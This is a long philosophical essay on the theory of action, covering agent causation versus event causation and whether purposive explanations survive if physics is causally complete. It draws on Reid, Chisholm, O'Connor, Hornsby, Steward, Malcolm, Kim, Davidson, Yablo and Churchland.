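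Suppose the woman in the kitchen has one glass of water left and is deciding whether to drink it or give it to a guest. A neuroscientist who has scanned her brain tells her that she will give it away. Even if his predictions are always right, this one doesn't help her decide. She needs to think about which of them is thirstier. She also can't just watch to see what her hand does, as she might watch for an aftershock. Anscombe noticed a similar difference in what people say about the future. "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, whereas "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention, and we can ask the speaker what the walk is for.

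This seems to be true of deciding, but it doesn't follow that nobody else can see an action. The guest can see the woman reach for a glass, and can warn her that it contains vinegar. A defender of the strong view might say that the guest sees this only by imagining himself in her place. But he doesn't do the same with the lamp swinging above her, so he needs some way of telling from outside which of the two has a point of view. Anscombe avoids this problem because she thought practical knowledge is knowledge of public events. The man knows in a special way that he is pumping, but anyone passing the house could see that he is.

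The strong view also seems to set aside the question of what in nature gives the woman a standpoint from which to decide, when an earthquake, also made of matter, has none. A defender might reply that the question is confused, because it calls for a scientist's kind of description where only the agent's will do. That would be a good reply if the two descriptions never met, but they meet when the woman decides to give the water away and then her arm, which a physiologist can study like any other object, carries the glass across the table.

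## Can a person, rather than an event in the person, be a cause?

When the woman carries the glass to her guest, a physiologist can trace the movement of her arm back through her muscles and nerves to events in her brain. A causalist will add that she wanted the guest to have the water and intended to give it to him. Each item in this account is an event or a state that leads to the next, much as strain in a rock leads to a slip and the slip to a falling glass. Some philosophers object that the woman herself is missing from the account, since she seems to be only the place where these events and states occur.

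### The missing agent

Thomas Nagel thought that when we view a person from outside, as one part of nature, the person seems to disappear into the circumstances of the action, and "nothing of him is left to intervene". Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, finds the same problem in Hume's account of what happens inside people. Hume had learned from anatomy that a volition first moves nerves and "animal spirits", and moves the limb only at the end of the process. He concluded that we have the power to move animal spirits but not our limbs. Hornsby replies that we plainly can move our limbs, and she attributes Hume's mistake to the idea that causation always runs from one event to another.

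The mistake may be simpler than that. Someone who can press a switch can turn on a light, even though the current must first travel through a wire. Similarly, someone whose volitions reliably lead to her arm rising can raise her arm.

David Velleman gave a more troubling example in 1992. A man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had led him, over several weeks, to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his replies. His desires caused an intention, which caused what he said, but he may feel that his resentment was speaking, not him. Velleman concluded that the standard story leaves out the agent's participation, and so does not describe human action at its fullest.

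To avoid adding the agent as a further cause, he looked for a mental state that could play the agent's causal role and that the agent could not disown. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can step back from her resentment and ask whether to act on it, but the desire to act on reasons is what moves her to ask, so she can't step back from it in the same way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele objects that a desire can't be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither; the agent is the human being who acts. The man who quarrels with his friend does participate, though in a defective way, and the standard theory was only meant to say what intentional action is, not what the best kind is like. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, answers that philosophers should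 start with the paradigm cases, because we count other things as actions according to how closely they resemble those. He thinks our capacity to chew gum raises few interesting questions compared with our capacity to deliberate about alternative futures and bring one about for a good reason.

Mele's question seems to be the important one for the contrast with comets and earthquakes, though Velleman may be right about where the hardest problems lie. The quarrelling man already differs from an earthquake because he meant his remarks to hurt, and a theory on which people are agents only at their most reflective would not explain this difference.

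Hornsby thinks the standard story leaves the agent out of ordinary actions too, so adding another mental state can't help. In one of her examples, a woman decides she shouldn't take a chocolate and keeps her arm still. In another, someone lets the telephone ring. Both do something intentionally, but there is no event that is their doing it. The same is true of the hunger striker who sits in front of her meal. We also explain these cases the way we explain movements. "She spoiled the show because she wanted revenge on the producer" may be true whether she drugged the leading performer or just failed to turn up. Hornsby infers that such explanations are about why a person did something, not why an event occurred.

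This shows that we can't define everything people do intentionally as a movement with certain causes, but not that the agent is something more than the events and states in her. A sea wall can explain why a town did not flood, even though its not flooding was not an event. Similarly, a causalist can say that the woman's desire for revenge explains why she never set out for the theatre.

The complaint also depends on the assumption that if events in the woman cause her arm to move, then she does not. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, compares this with the worry that brain events leave no causal role for mental events, and points out that we can reject the assumption in both cases. An earthquake consists largely of a rupture spreading along a fault, and describing the rupture doesn't imply that there was no earthquake. The causalist likewise accepts that the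 woman moves the glass, and tries to say what her moving it consists in. Examples like the climber's suggest that this attempt at reduction may fail, but they don't show that we must count the woman herself as an additional cause.

### The staff, the hand and the man

Philosophers who believe in agent causation hold that a person can cause something, and that this does not consist in its being caused by events in the person.

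Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Hume, is the usual starting point. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he held that agents cause some of their actions by exerting an active power, and that whether they exert it is up to them. He thought this idea of power too simple to define, as Maria Alvarez notes in her essay *Thomas Reid*. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788), he described a moral agent's liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will". He compared motives to advice, which a person can take or ignore.

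Reid denied that anything without a mind has active power, so on his view the sun does not, strictly speaking, pull a comet. The law of gravity describes how comets move, but it can't move them, just as the rules of navigation can't sail a ship. Reid thought some agent, perhaps God, must move them in accordance with the law. For him, a person differs in kind from an earthquake because only the person is really a cause.

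In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Roderick Chisholm (1964) revived the idea by arguing from moral responsibility. He imagines that one man has shot another. If someone else forced the man's finger onto the trigger, or hypnotised him, he was not responsible for the shooting. Chisholm thinks the same is true if the man's own beliefs and desires caused it, since they would then have overcome him as a flood breaks a weak dam. But if nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it either. He concludes that, if the man was responsible, at least one event involved in the act must have been caused by something other than an event, and that this cause can only be the man himself.

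Chisholm illustrates how this might work with a sentence from Aristotle, in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. Events in the man's brain moved his muscles, which moved his hand, and the hand's motion caused the staff's, which caused the stone's. Chisholm calls this kind of causation, in which one event causes another, "transeunt". But the man himself caused some event, presumably in his brain, and Chisholm calls this "immanent" causation. In his view, no other event made the man cause it, so each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved".

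People don't seem to do anything to their brains, and some don't know that they have one. Chisholm answers this objection with Melden's distinction between doing something and making something happen. A man who picks up a staff also disturbs the air and frees some blades of grass that the staff was pressing down, perhaps without knowing it. He makes the brain event happen in the same sense, except that it comes before the staff moves, while the disturbance of the air results from the staff's motion.

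The argument from responsibility depends on the premise that if the man's desires caused the shot, he could not have done anything else. But if Anscombe was right that causes need not make their effects inevitable, his desires could have caused him to shoot even though he might have held his fire.

Suppose the woman's reasons for drinking the last of the water and her reasons for giving it away leave both decisions open. Derk Pereboom answers that if those reasons, and other events like them, are the only causes, then nothing about her settles which decision occurs. Her decision seems to be a matter of chance, and so not up to her in the way responsibility requires. This is a strong argument about free will, but it gives less support to the idea that action as such needs an agent-cause. Even if her decision to give the water away was partly chance, she still carried it to her guest in order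 to help him. Pereboom himself considers the general argument that event-causal theories leave out the agent "significantly weaker" than his argument about freedom.

### What do the agent's reasons do?

If the woman, and not her thirst, causes her reach, it is unclear how her thirst explains it. Chisholm tries to make sense of Leibniz's remark that motives can "incline without necessitating". He describes an official who would never ask for a bribe but couldn't bring himself to stop someone from leaving $10,000 behind his garage. According to Chisholm, a motive inclines a person without necessitating when the person, like this official, can resist making something happen but can't resist letting it happen.

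But most motives are not like this. If the woman is only slightly thirsty, she can easily resist reaching for the glass, and just as easily prevent someone else from bringing it to her. By Chisholm's definition, her thirst does not even incline her to drink, though it may fully explain why she does.

In *Action and Purpose* (1966), Richard Taylor, who had earlier attacked the feedback theory of purpose, argued that agency and purpose are both irreducible. On his view, if I move my finger, I am the cause of its moving, and no statement about events inside me means the same thing, because any of those events might have made my finger move without my moving it. If I move it in order to ring a bell, I also have a purpose, but stating that purpose doesn't give a cause. Lee (1999), in *Taylor's Agency Theory*, summarises this as the view that people act for reasons, but their reasons don't cause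 what they do.

Taylor therefore has one answer to what brought the movement about and another to what it was for, but nothing connects the two. Larry wanted both a haircut and a soda, and went to Gus's only for the haircut. Larry is the cause of his trip whichever reason he acted on, so adding him as a cause doesn't help with Davidson's challenge. Taylor can only say that getting a haircut was in fact Larry's purpose. In another book, Taylor admitted that his conception of people was "strange indeed, if not positively mysterious".

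Timothy O'Connor tries to make agent causation less strange. In *Agent causation*, he proposes to call people "not wholly moved movers" instead of unmoved ones. He regards agent causation and event causation as two species of a single basic relation, which he calls causal production. He worked out the role of reasons most fully in *Persons and Causes* (2000). On that account, what an agent directly causes is an intention, and the intention includes what the action is for. Slightly simplified, the woman reaches in order to satisfy her desire for a drink if:

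1. she already wanted a drink and believed that reaching for the glass would get her one;
2. she herself caused an intention to reach for it now in order to satisfy that desire;
3. she still wants the drink as she reaches, and intends her reaching to get it; and
4. the intention she caused keeps the reach going until it is complete.

This is a better answer to Davidson's challenge than Taylor's. Larry went for a haircut because he caused an intention to get a haircut, and that intention guided him to Gus's. But we can still ask why he caused that intention rather than an intention to buy a soda. O'Connor later suggested that reasons give an agent a stronger tendency to cause some intentions than others, without producing the intentions themselves.

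This is hard to tell apart from the view that reasons are causes. In Dretske's terms, the desire for a haircut would be a structuring cause, like the wiring that determines what happens when the general turns his key. O'Connor could accept that and insist that only Larry triggers the action. But then O'Connor and the causalist would agree about most of what Larry's reasons do, and disagree about whether events alone could have triggered the action.

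### Timing, explanation and properties

C. D. Broad asked how an agent could explain *when* something happens. Suppose the woman has been sitting at the table for an hour and reaches for the glass at noon. If she is the whole cause, and she was there all along, nothing seems to explain why she reached at noon rather than at half past eleven. A tremor doesn't raise this problem, because it occurred just before the glass fell.

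O'Connor can reply that the woman changes. She gets thirstier, notices the glass and finishes her conversation, and each of these changes affects what she has a tendency to do. That is plausible, but it makes events responsible for much of the timing. Another reply is that some things happen at a particular time without any relevant change beforehand. A radium nucleus can last for a thousand years and then decay at noon, and physicists know of no earlier event that explains why it decayed then. So an agent-cause that doesn't explain the timing is at least not absurd. But the analogy is limited, because the woman, unlike the nucleus, may have chosen when to act.

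In "Agency" (1971), Davidson presented a dilemma about whether the woman's causing her simplest movement is an event distinct from the movement. If it is, it looks like something else she did, and we can ask how she did that. If it isn't, "she caused the movement" seems to add nothing to "she moved".

Chisholm had already considered a similar objection. He admits that all he can say about the difference between a brain event that just happens and one that the man causes is that the man caused the second. But he thinks causation between events raises the same problem. If someone asks what we add to "B happened and then A happened" when we say that B caused A, we can only answer that B caused A. Following Reid, he suggests that we would have no idea of causation without the experience of our own power to produce effects.

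That may be where the idea comes from, but according to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, we do have more to say about events. For example, we can say that similar tremors knock down similar glasses, and that this glass would still be on the table if there had been no tremor. But the woman would have been in the kitchen whether or not she reached, so mentioning only her doesn't tell us what made the difference. This objection seems right. We learn something when O'Connor adds her reasons and her intention, but a causalist mentions those too.

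Another question in the same notes is whether Bob's causing a brain event is itself caused. If it isn't, it seems random. If Bob causes it, we can ask the same question about his causing of *that*, and so on without end. O'Connor answers that we can bring about one event's causing another only by bringing about the first event. Bob is not an event, so nothing could count as making him cause something. His causing the brain event is uncaused but not random, because it is an exercise of his control.

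Agent causation stops the regress, but it relies on the idea of control without explaining what an agent's exercise of control consists in. Markus Schlosser, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that it can't explain this. Causalists don't have a full explanation either, but they can give part of one. For example, they can say that someone who lets go of a rope on purpose would have pulled his fingers free if the rope had been sticky.

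Randolph Clarke raised a more general difficulty in 2003, after developing one of the most careful versions of the theory himself. Things have their causal powers because of their properties. A stone breaks a window because it is heavy and moving fast, so the cause seems to be the stone's being heavy and moving fast, which is a state or an event. If this is true of things in general, then causation by a person is also causation by events and states in the person.

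A defender of agent causation can reply that a property may explain why a thing has a power without being what exercises that power. A knife can cut bread because it is sharp, but its sharpness doesn't cut the bread. I think this is a good reply, but it works just as well for knives as for people, so if it saves agent causation, it also makes agent causation extremely common.

### Acts of will without causes

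Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann avoid agent causation in a different way. They hold that an action begins with a volition, a simple mental act that is by nature an action, regardless of what, if anything, caused it. Ginet thinks we can recognise it by a distinctive feeling, as if we were directly making it happen. McCann points out that nobody decides something by accident, so deciding seems to be intentional in itself.

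Gilbert Ryle objected that if a volition is what makes a movement voluntary, we need another volition to make the first one voluntary, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this begs the question, because volitions are supposed to need nothing further to make them acts. But volitionists then assume what we wanted to explain, which is what makes something an act. Suppose a surgeon's electrode set off an event that felt exactly like deciding to raise an arm. If that event isn't the patient's act, the feeling isn't enough to make it one, and if it is, she can act without any control over what she does.

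The complaint about the missing agent also applies here. If nothing causes the woman's volition, she seems to be only the place where it occurs. And since most philosophers now think that volitions depend on brain events, the theory seems to require uncaused events in the brain.

### Acids, bombs and drivers

Chisholm assumed that among inanimate things, only events are causes. E. J. Lowe rejects this in *Personal Agency* (2008). He thinks that when a bomb's explosion is said to have caused a bridge to collapse, this is true because the bomb caused the collapse by exploding, since bombs have causal powers and explosions don't. Erasmus Mayr makes a similar point in *Understanding Human Agency* (2011). Acid has an active power to dissolve metal, and when it does so, the acid itself is at work, not only some event that happens to it.

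If they are right, a person being a cause is no more mysterious than acid being one. But then the sun pulls the comet in the same sense as the woman pulls a glass towards her, so being a substance that causes things doesn't set her apart. The earthquake differs from both because it is an event rather than a substance, so on Lowe's view we should say that the moving rock shook the glass off the table.

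Both philosophers therefore need something else to distinguish people. Lowe appeals to the will, which he regards as a power that people exercise spontaneously and in the light of reasons. He compares its spontaneity with that of a decaying radium atom, so only the responsiveness to reasons distinguishes people. Mayr holds that someone who acts for a reason is following a standard of what would count as success or be justified, and that we can't reduce this to causes. Both accounts distinguish the woman by how her action is related to reasons, which a philosopher who thinks that only events are causes could also accept.

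Hornsby also wants to make the agent's role ordinary, but she denies that agents cause their actions. A driver who slams on her brakes causes the car to stop. The car's stopping is an effect of her action, and her action is her bringing it about. If we say that she also causes the action, we have to place her before the first brain event in the causal chain, where she looks like an intruder.

This avoids much of the mystery in Chisholm's theory. But a driver who faints and slumps onto the pedal also brings the car to a stop. Hornsby deals with such cases in another essay, *Agency and Alienation*. On her account, someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it, she thereby exercises her capacity to raise it at will, and it rises because she tries. Hornsby accepts that this is circular. The account is causal but requires no special kind of cause. It depends on the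 person's capacity to move at will, which rocks lack and which the fainting driver isn't exercising.

### Animals that settle things

Helen Steward agrees that people are not the only agents, but she excludes acids. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that an agent is an animal that can move its own body and thereby settle how things will go. A cat on a wall settles whether and when it jumps. Her argument that this is incompatible with determinism goes roughly as follows:

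1. To act is to settle, at the time, something that nothing had settled before, such as exactly how one's body will move.
2. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature had already settled everything.
3. So if determinism is true, nothing ever acts.

A common objection to theories of this kind is that if an action isn't determined, it must be a matter of luck. Steward replies that agents don't need to be able to do things they have no reason to do. If someone offers a very thirsty woman water, she need not be able to throw it on the floor. It is enough that she could have refrained from moving just then, or moved slightly differently.

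The first step is doubtful. If determinism is true, it was already certain a thousand years ago that a player would score in the last minute of a football match, but the goal still decided the match, because the result depended on it. Steward would say that the goal then only passes on what something else had settled. But if so, we could find out from physics that no cat has ever stalked a bird. It seems much easier to believe that cats can act in a deterministic world. Steward thinks we have far better evidence that animals act than that determinism is true, so we should reject determinism. We could draw that conclusion, though, only if we were already sure that action and determinism are incompatible.

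Steward draws the sharpest line since Reid's, though in a different place. She puts the woman and the cat on one side and comets, earthquakes, acids and torpedoes on the other, but is less certain about very simple creatures. She also believes that an animal as a whole can determine what its parts do, which is the claim that most needs support from biology.

In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), Henry Potter and the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argue that eight features together make a system a cause in its own right. The system must keep itself out of equilibrium with its surroundings, persist through time, be active without outside prompting, and work as an integrated whole. Physics at the smallest scale must leave some of its behaviour open, and many different arrangements of its smallest parts must be able to realise the same state of the whole. Its past must have shaped how it responds,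 and things must be able to go well or badly for it. All eight features are matters of degree.

A comet has almost none of these features, apart from lasting a long time, but a hurricane has several. It stays out of equilibrium for days, it is active, its parts depend on one another, and countless arrangements of molecules could make up the same storm. If small-scale physics leaves the behaviour of living things open, it presumably does the same for storms. So a bacterium differs from a hurricane on this list mainly because its own past and its ancestors' past have shaped how it responds, and because it can do well or badly. Those differences are important, but someone who believes that all causes are events can accept them as easily as Potter and Mitchell can.

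## If physical causes suffice, do purposes explain anything?

Potter and Mitchell think that small-scale physics must leave some of an agent's behaviour open. Suppose instead that it leaves nothing open, and that a neuroscientist can explain every movement of the woman's arm by events in her nerves and muscles. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Norman Malcolm (1968) argued that nobody would then ever move in order to do anything.

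### The man on the ladder

Malcolm used "mechanism" to mean the view that some neurological theory completely explains human movement. The theory's laws would have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m". They would cover every movement except those caused by an outside force, as when someone pushes my arm up, and they would not mention desires, goals or intentions.

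Malcolm imagined a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If mechanism is true, the man's neural states were sufficient for his movements.
2. So he would have moved up the ladder in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. So he did not move up the ladder because he wanted his hat.

Malcolm imagined a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor opens the door. If turning the knob had no effect on the motor, the man did not open the door. Malcolm thought a complete neural explanation of the man's movements raises the same doubt about whether he even moved his hand.

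Malcolm also thought that neuroscience could not explain more deeply why people pursue their goals. If a man wants his hat, believes he has to climb a ladder to get it, and nothing stands in his way, then he climbs. Malcolm took this to be true because of what "want" means, so no discovery about neurons could explain or refute it. If mechanism were correct, he thought, this would still be true, but it would never apply to anyone, because nobody would have wants or intentions. And since asserting something is an intentional act, nobody could then assert that mechanism was correct.

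The second step of the argument about the ladder is the weak one. Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that a sufficient neural cause does not make the desire unnecessary. Suppose that, by a law of nature, the man wants his hat exactly when his brain is in a certain state. Then if he had not wanted it, his brain would have been in a different state, and he would have stayed on the ground. The door is different because the motor would have opened it whatever the man did with the knob.

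This is a good reply to Malcolm, but it does not show that the desire causes anything. The man's neural state might produce both his desire and his climbing, as in Capraru's comparison with the barometer and the storm.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

In *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, Jaegwon Kim (1990) returned to the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman and defended the principle that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation". So if a neural explanation and a purposive one are both correct, at least one must be incomplete or depend on the other.

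Kim and others developed a similar argument about causes, which philosophers call the exclusion argument. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, presents the problem as a set of inconsistent claims, at least one of which we need a principled reason to reject. Applied to the woman in her kitchen, the claims are roughly these:

1. Her desire for a drink causes her arm to move.
2. Her desire is distinct from anything physical in her.
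3. Every physical event that has a cause, including her arm's moving, has a sufficient physical cause.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, except in unusual cases of double causing.

Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, points out that if a man is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment, either would have killed him without the other. He adds that we do not think of actions in this way. We do not believe that your arm would still have gone up if you hadn't wanted to lift it. It would also be an astonishing coincidence if two separate causes occurred together every time anyone acted.

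Each of the main positions gives up one of the four claims.

| View | Claim it rejects | The woman's desire, on this view |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | 1 | An effect of her brain that has no effects on her body |
| Eliminativism | 1 | Does not exist |
| Identity theory | 2 | A kind of brain state |
| Anomalous monism | 2 | A brain event, though no strict law connects desires with kinds of brain event |
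| Functionalism | 2 or 4 | A state that does a certain job, which her brain state does |
| Difference-making theories | 4 | A cause that does not compete with the brain state it depends on |
| Interactive dualism | 3 | A non-physical cause of physical events |
| Dupré's pluralism | 3 | One of many causes that physics does not cover |

"Reductive materialism" can mean that every event in the woman is a physical event, that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state, or that physical explanations could replace purposive ones. Malcolm's argument is about replacement, while the exclusion argument is about what desires are. Someone who accepts claims 1, 3 and 4 must conclude that the woman's desire is something physical, but it does not follow that we could stop mentioning it.

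Few philosophers accept epiphenomenalism. If my thirst doesn't make me go to the fridge for a beer, Papineau writes, we will have to rethink most of what we assume about human life. He believes people are drawn to the view only because they are convinced that a physical account leaves out consciousness. They might be right about that, but it is much more obvious that thirst makes people drink.

### Is a desire a brain state?

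According to the identity theory, wanting a drink is a kind of brain state, and we can reduce the desire to that state as physicists reduced temperature to molecular motion. If so, the desire and the brain state are not competing causes, because they are the same cause.

Malcolm thought it made no sense to say that an intention is a brain process. He argued that to discover this, we would have to find out where in the brain the intention is, and that we could only stipulate that it is wherever the process is. But physicists identified a gas's temperature with molecular motion because doing so explained how gases behave, and they did not have to locate the temperature first.

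A more serious problem is that an octopus can presumably want food although its brain is very unlike ours. Functionalists therefore define a mental state by what it does. Very roughly, to want water is to be in a state that lack of water tends to produce and that leads to drinking when the animal believes water is in reach. One physical state may play this role in a human and a different one in an octopus.

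Functionalism also deals with one of Malcolm's objections to epiphenomenalism. He argued that if brain states merely happened to cause both intentions and movements, people might always do what they intended *not* to do. For a functionalist this is impossible, because a state that regularly kept people off ladders would not be an intention to climb one.

But if wanting water consists in having some state that plays the right causal role, it is not obvious that the wanting causes anything beyond what the particular brain state causes. Papineau answers that we should understand causation broadly, so that if a physical state guarantees that the woman wants water, her wanting water causes whatever that state causes. Kim would say that this calls the desire a cause even though it contributes nothing to the effect.

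Papineau raises another difficulty for functionalists, who must explain why thirst leads to the same behaviour in everyone if it is physically different in different people. He imagines that everyone who eats nothing but reheated Brussels sprouts gets inflamed knees and ankles, but that a virus causes the inflammation in one person, uric acid in another, and a missing nutrient in a third. We would not believe that this was a coincidence. He thinks selection explains the similarity in the case of the mind, because it preserves whatever state makes an animal drink when it needs water, however that state is physically built.

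Papineau concludes that sciences whose categories do not result from selection must reduce to physics, whereas psychology need not. This would be one way the woman differs from an earthquake. Nothing selects earthquakes for their effects, so if slips in the rock regularly have similar results, we should expect the slips to have something physical in common. Different versions of thirst might have in common only that they get the animal to drink.

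### Anomalous monism

Davidson reached a different kind of materialism by combining three claims that look inconsistent:

1. Some mental events cause physical events.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
3. There are no strict laws about mental events described as mental.

Since Davidson expected strict laws to be stated in physical terms, a desire that causes the woman's reach must have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. He called this view "anomalous monism" because all events are physical but the mental does not fit into strict laws. He was a materialist about each mental event, but he did not claim that desires are a kind of brain state.

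Davidson's argument for the third claim, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, depends on how we find out what people think. We can't attribute beliefs one at a time, because we have to find a person broadly consistent in order to treat her as having beliefs at all. If the woman seems to say that her glass is both full and empty, we suspect that we have misunderstood her. A geologist measuring the strain in a rock doesn't apply this standard of consistency. Davidson thought that a strict law connecting beliefs with brain states would force us to ignore either this standard or the standards we use for physical measurement.

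Beliefs and strain do differ in this way, but the difference may lie in our evidence for them. We might rely on someone's rationality to find out what she believes and still discover that a certain brain state always accompanies the belief.

Murray (1995) writes in *Is Davidson's Theory of Action Consistent?* that the theory "generated a small industry of criticism". Much of it concerned whether mental properties have any effects. Ted Honderich observed that when someone puts green pears on a scale, the pointer moves because of their weight, not their colour. In Dretske's example, a soprano's singing shatters a glass, but the meaning of her words makes no difference. If strict laws cover the woman's desire only as a physical event, then perhaps its being a desire for water makes no difference either.

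Davidson answered in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that events cause other events however we describe them, so it is a mistake to ask which property of a desire did the causing. He added that two events can't differ mentally without differing physically, so an event's mental properties do make a difference to what it causes. But the pears can't differ in colour without differing physically either, and their colour is still irrelevant to the scale's reading. Davidson may be entitled to say that the woman's desire caused her reach, but he has not explained why learning that it was a desire *for water* tells us so much about the reach.

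### A pigeon that pecks at red

Stephen Yablo's principle that causes should be proportional to their effects offers an answer. In his best-known example, from 1992, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so by Malcolm's reasoning its being red was irrelevant. But she would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. "She pecked because it was red" is therefore a better explanation, because it leaves out the particular shade, which made no difference to whether she pecked.

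Being scarlet is one way of being red, so red and scarlet are not two separate causes that happened to occur together, as the bullet and the lightning did. Yablo thought that being in a particular neural state is, similarly, one way of wanting a drink. The woman would still have wanted the water and reached for it if a few of her neurons had fired a little differently, but she would have left the glass where it was if she had not wanted it.

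Christian List and Peter Menzies made this more precise in 2009. They hold that a cause makes the difference to an effect if the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. Suppose the woman's desire could consist in neural pattern A, B or C, and today it consists in A. If A had not occurred, B would have.

- If B would also have led her to reach, then A did not make the difference, since she would have reached without it. Her desire did.
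- If B would have left her hand on the table, then A made the difference and her desire did not, since she could easily have had the desire without reaching.

So whether the mental cause excludes the neural one, or the other way round, depends on how her brain works. List and Menzies concluded that claim 4, understood in terms of difference-making, is not a general truth about causes.

James Woodward's theory is similar but starts from experiments. Roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first. We can move a barometer's needle with a finger while the air pressure stays the same, and no storm follows, so the barometer is not a cause of storms. To test the woman's desire in the same way, we would have to change what she wants while keeping her brain exactly as it is. If her brain settles what she wants, nobody could do this even in principle, so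 we can't use this test to show that her desire isn't a cause. Similarly, we can't change a football team's total while keeping every player's goals the same, but the total still determines who wins.

This reply needs more than Goldman's law of nature. If a law merely connected the desire with a separate brain state, we could coherently imagine breaking the connection, and the desire might then be like the barometer. Woodward needs the brain state to determine what she wants, as the goals the players score determine the total.

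A critic may say that proportionality only tells us which explanation is more useful, because the scarlet of the triangle surely did cause the peck and the neural pattern surely did cause the reach. That seems right, and it is a reason not to accept List and Menzies' definition as an account of every cause. But it does not show that being red, or wanting water, causes nothing. The exact motion of the ground was also sufficient for the glass to fall, and nobody infers that the strength of the tremor explains nothing. If the exclusion argument worked against desires, it would also work against most of what seismologists say about earthquakes.

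So there is a good case that purposes can explain movements even if physics is complete. But the same reasoning applies to strong tremors and red triangles. This reasoning lets us count the woman's desire as a cause without supposing that it causes things in a special way.

*Mechanism and purpose* goes further and argues that Kim's principle is false, because a mechanistic and a purposive explanation of the same thing can each be complete. A mechanistic explanation shows how a mechanism produces an effect, while a purposive one shows how the means contribute to a goal. Kim could accept that we lose something by giving up the purposive explanation, such as the pattern Charles Taylor saw in a person's different ways of reaching one goal. Kim's principle rules out two complete explanations only if they are independent, and the woman's ability to switch from an empty jug to the tap seems to depend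 on her nerves.

### Might there be no purposes at all?

If her brain does not settle what she wants, perhaps she doesn't want anything. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and probably a false one. He argued that it has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, tells us almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how infants learn, and does not fit with the rest of science the way chemistry fits with physics. He expected neuroscience to replace it, and beliefs and desires to be discarded as phlogiston was.

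Alexander Rosenberg makes a more direct case in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011). To want water is to be in a state that is about water, and he denies that any clump of matter can be about another. He argues that natural selection is not precise enough to give brain states this property. Frogs that snapped at flies left more descendants, but in their ponds the flies were also the small dark moving things. Selection would have favoured the same frogs whether their brain states were about flies or about small dark moving things, so nothing makes one answer correct, and Rosenberg thinks the same is true of human brain states.

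Together, these arguments make the best case for elimination. Rosenberg's argument does not depend on any prediction about future neuroscience, and it challenges Millikan's and Dretske's accounts where they are weakest.

The usual objection is that eliminativists refute themselves, since they appear to believe that there are no beliefs and to write books in order to persuade us. Malcolm's point about asserting mechanism is an early version of this objection. Churchland replied with a parody in which someone who thinks that living things contain a vital spirit argues that anyone who denies this must lack one, and so must be dead and can be ignored. This argument begs the question, because it assumes that only vital spirit could make a person alive. The objection to eliminativism begs the question in the same way, because eliminativists expect a better science to explain, without mentioning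 beliefs, what people are doing when they speak.

The parody is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the objection is a proof. But biologists could explain in detail how things live without vital spirit, while eliminativists have no comparable explanation of how a sentence can be true, or evidence good, if nothing is about anything.

A more serious problem is that explanations by belief and desire work so well. If the woman says she will meet her guest at the station on Tuesday at noon, we can predict days in advance where her body will be, which no physiologist could do from her nerves. Psychologists have also improved on everyday talk, for instance with Dickinson's tests for habit, and we would hardly expect such progress from a theory as useless as phlogiston.

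Rosenberg can reply that a useful theory may still be false. But his frog example shows only that there is no fact of the matter about some fine distinctions. Perhaps nothing settles whether a frog is trying to catch flies or small dark things. That doesn't mean nothing settles whether the woman wants water or vinegar, since she spits out one and swallows the other.

### What is the evidence that physics is complete?

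The exclusion argument requires every one of the woman's movements to have a sufficient physical cause. No physics textbook contains completeness as a law, though philosophers often treat it as something physicists have established.

It is unclear what it means to say that physical causes suffice. Current physics is probably incomplete, and nobody knows what a finished physics will contain. Papineau proposes to define physics as whatever science we need to explain a familiar class of effects, such as the fall of a stone or the movement of the matter in an arm. Physics is then complete by definition, and the substantive claim is that it will not have to mention minds.

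Descartes believed that the total quantity of motion, meaning size multiplied by speed, stays the same, but that physical causes do not always fix the direction in which things move. He concluded that the mind could steer particles in the brain without speeding them up. Physicists later found that momentum, which has a direction, is conserved too, so the mind could not steer particles in this way without breaking a physical law.

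Conservation laws alone do not establish completeness, because they imply that energy never appears or disappears, but not that all energy is physical. A mind could have its own non-physical energy and exchange it with the body. Gibb's *Physical Determinability* sets out Papineau's two reasons for thinking that there is no such mental energy. The first is that forces that once seemed special have turned out to result from a few basic ones. The second is that physiologists who have examined living bodies in detail have found no sign of any other forces. Papineau considers completeness "fully established by over a century of empirical research".

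Gibb replies that completeness does not follow even if there is no mental energy. Papineau must also assume that nothing can redistribute energy without supplying some, and that a mind could influence the body only by changing the amount of energy in it or redistributing it. Dualists can reject either assumption. E. J. Lowe suggested that a mental event might explain why many separate chains of nerve impulses converge on one movement, without acting on any particular impulse. Gibb proposes that mental events prevent other events from interfering with a movement, and so allow physical causes to produce it.

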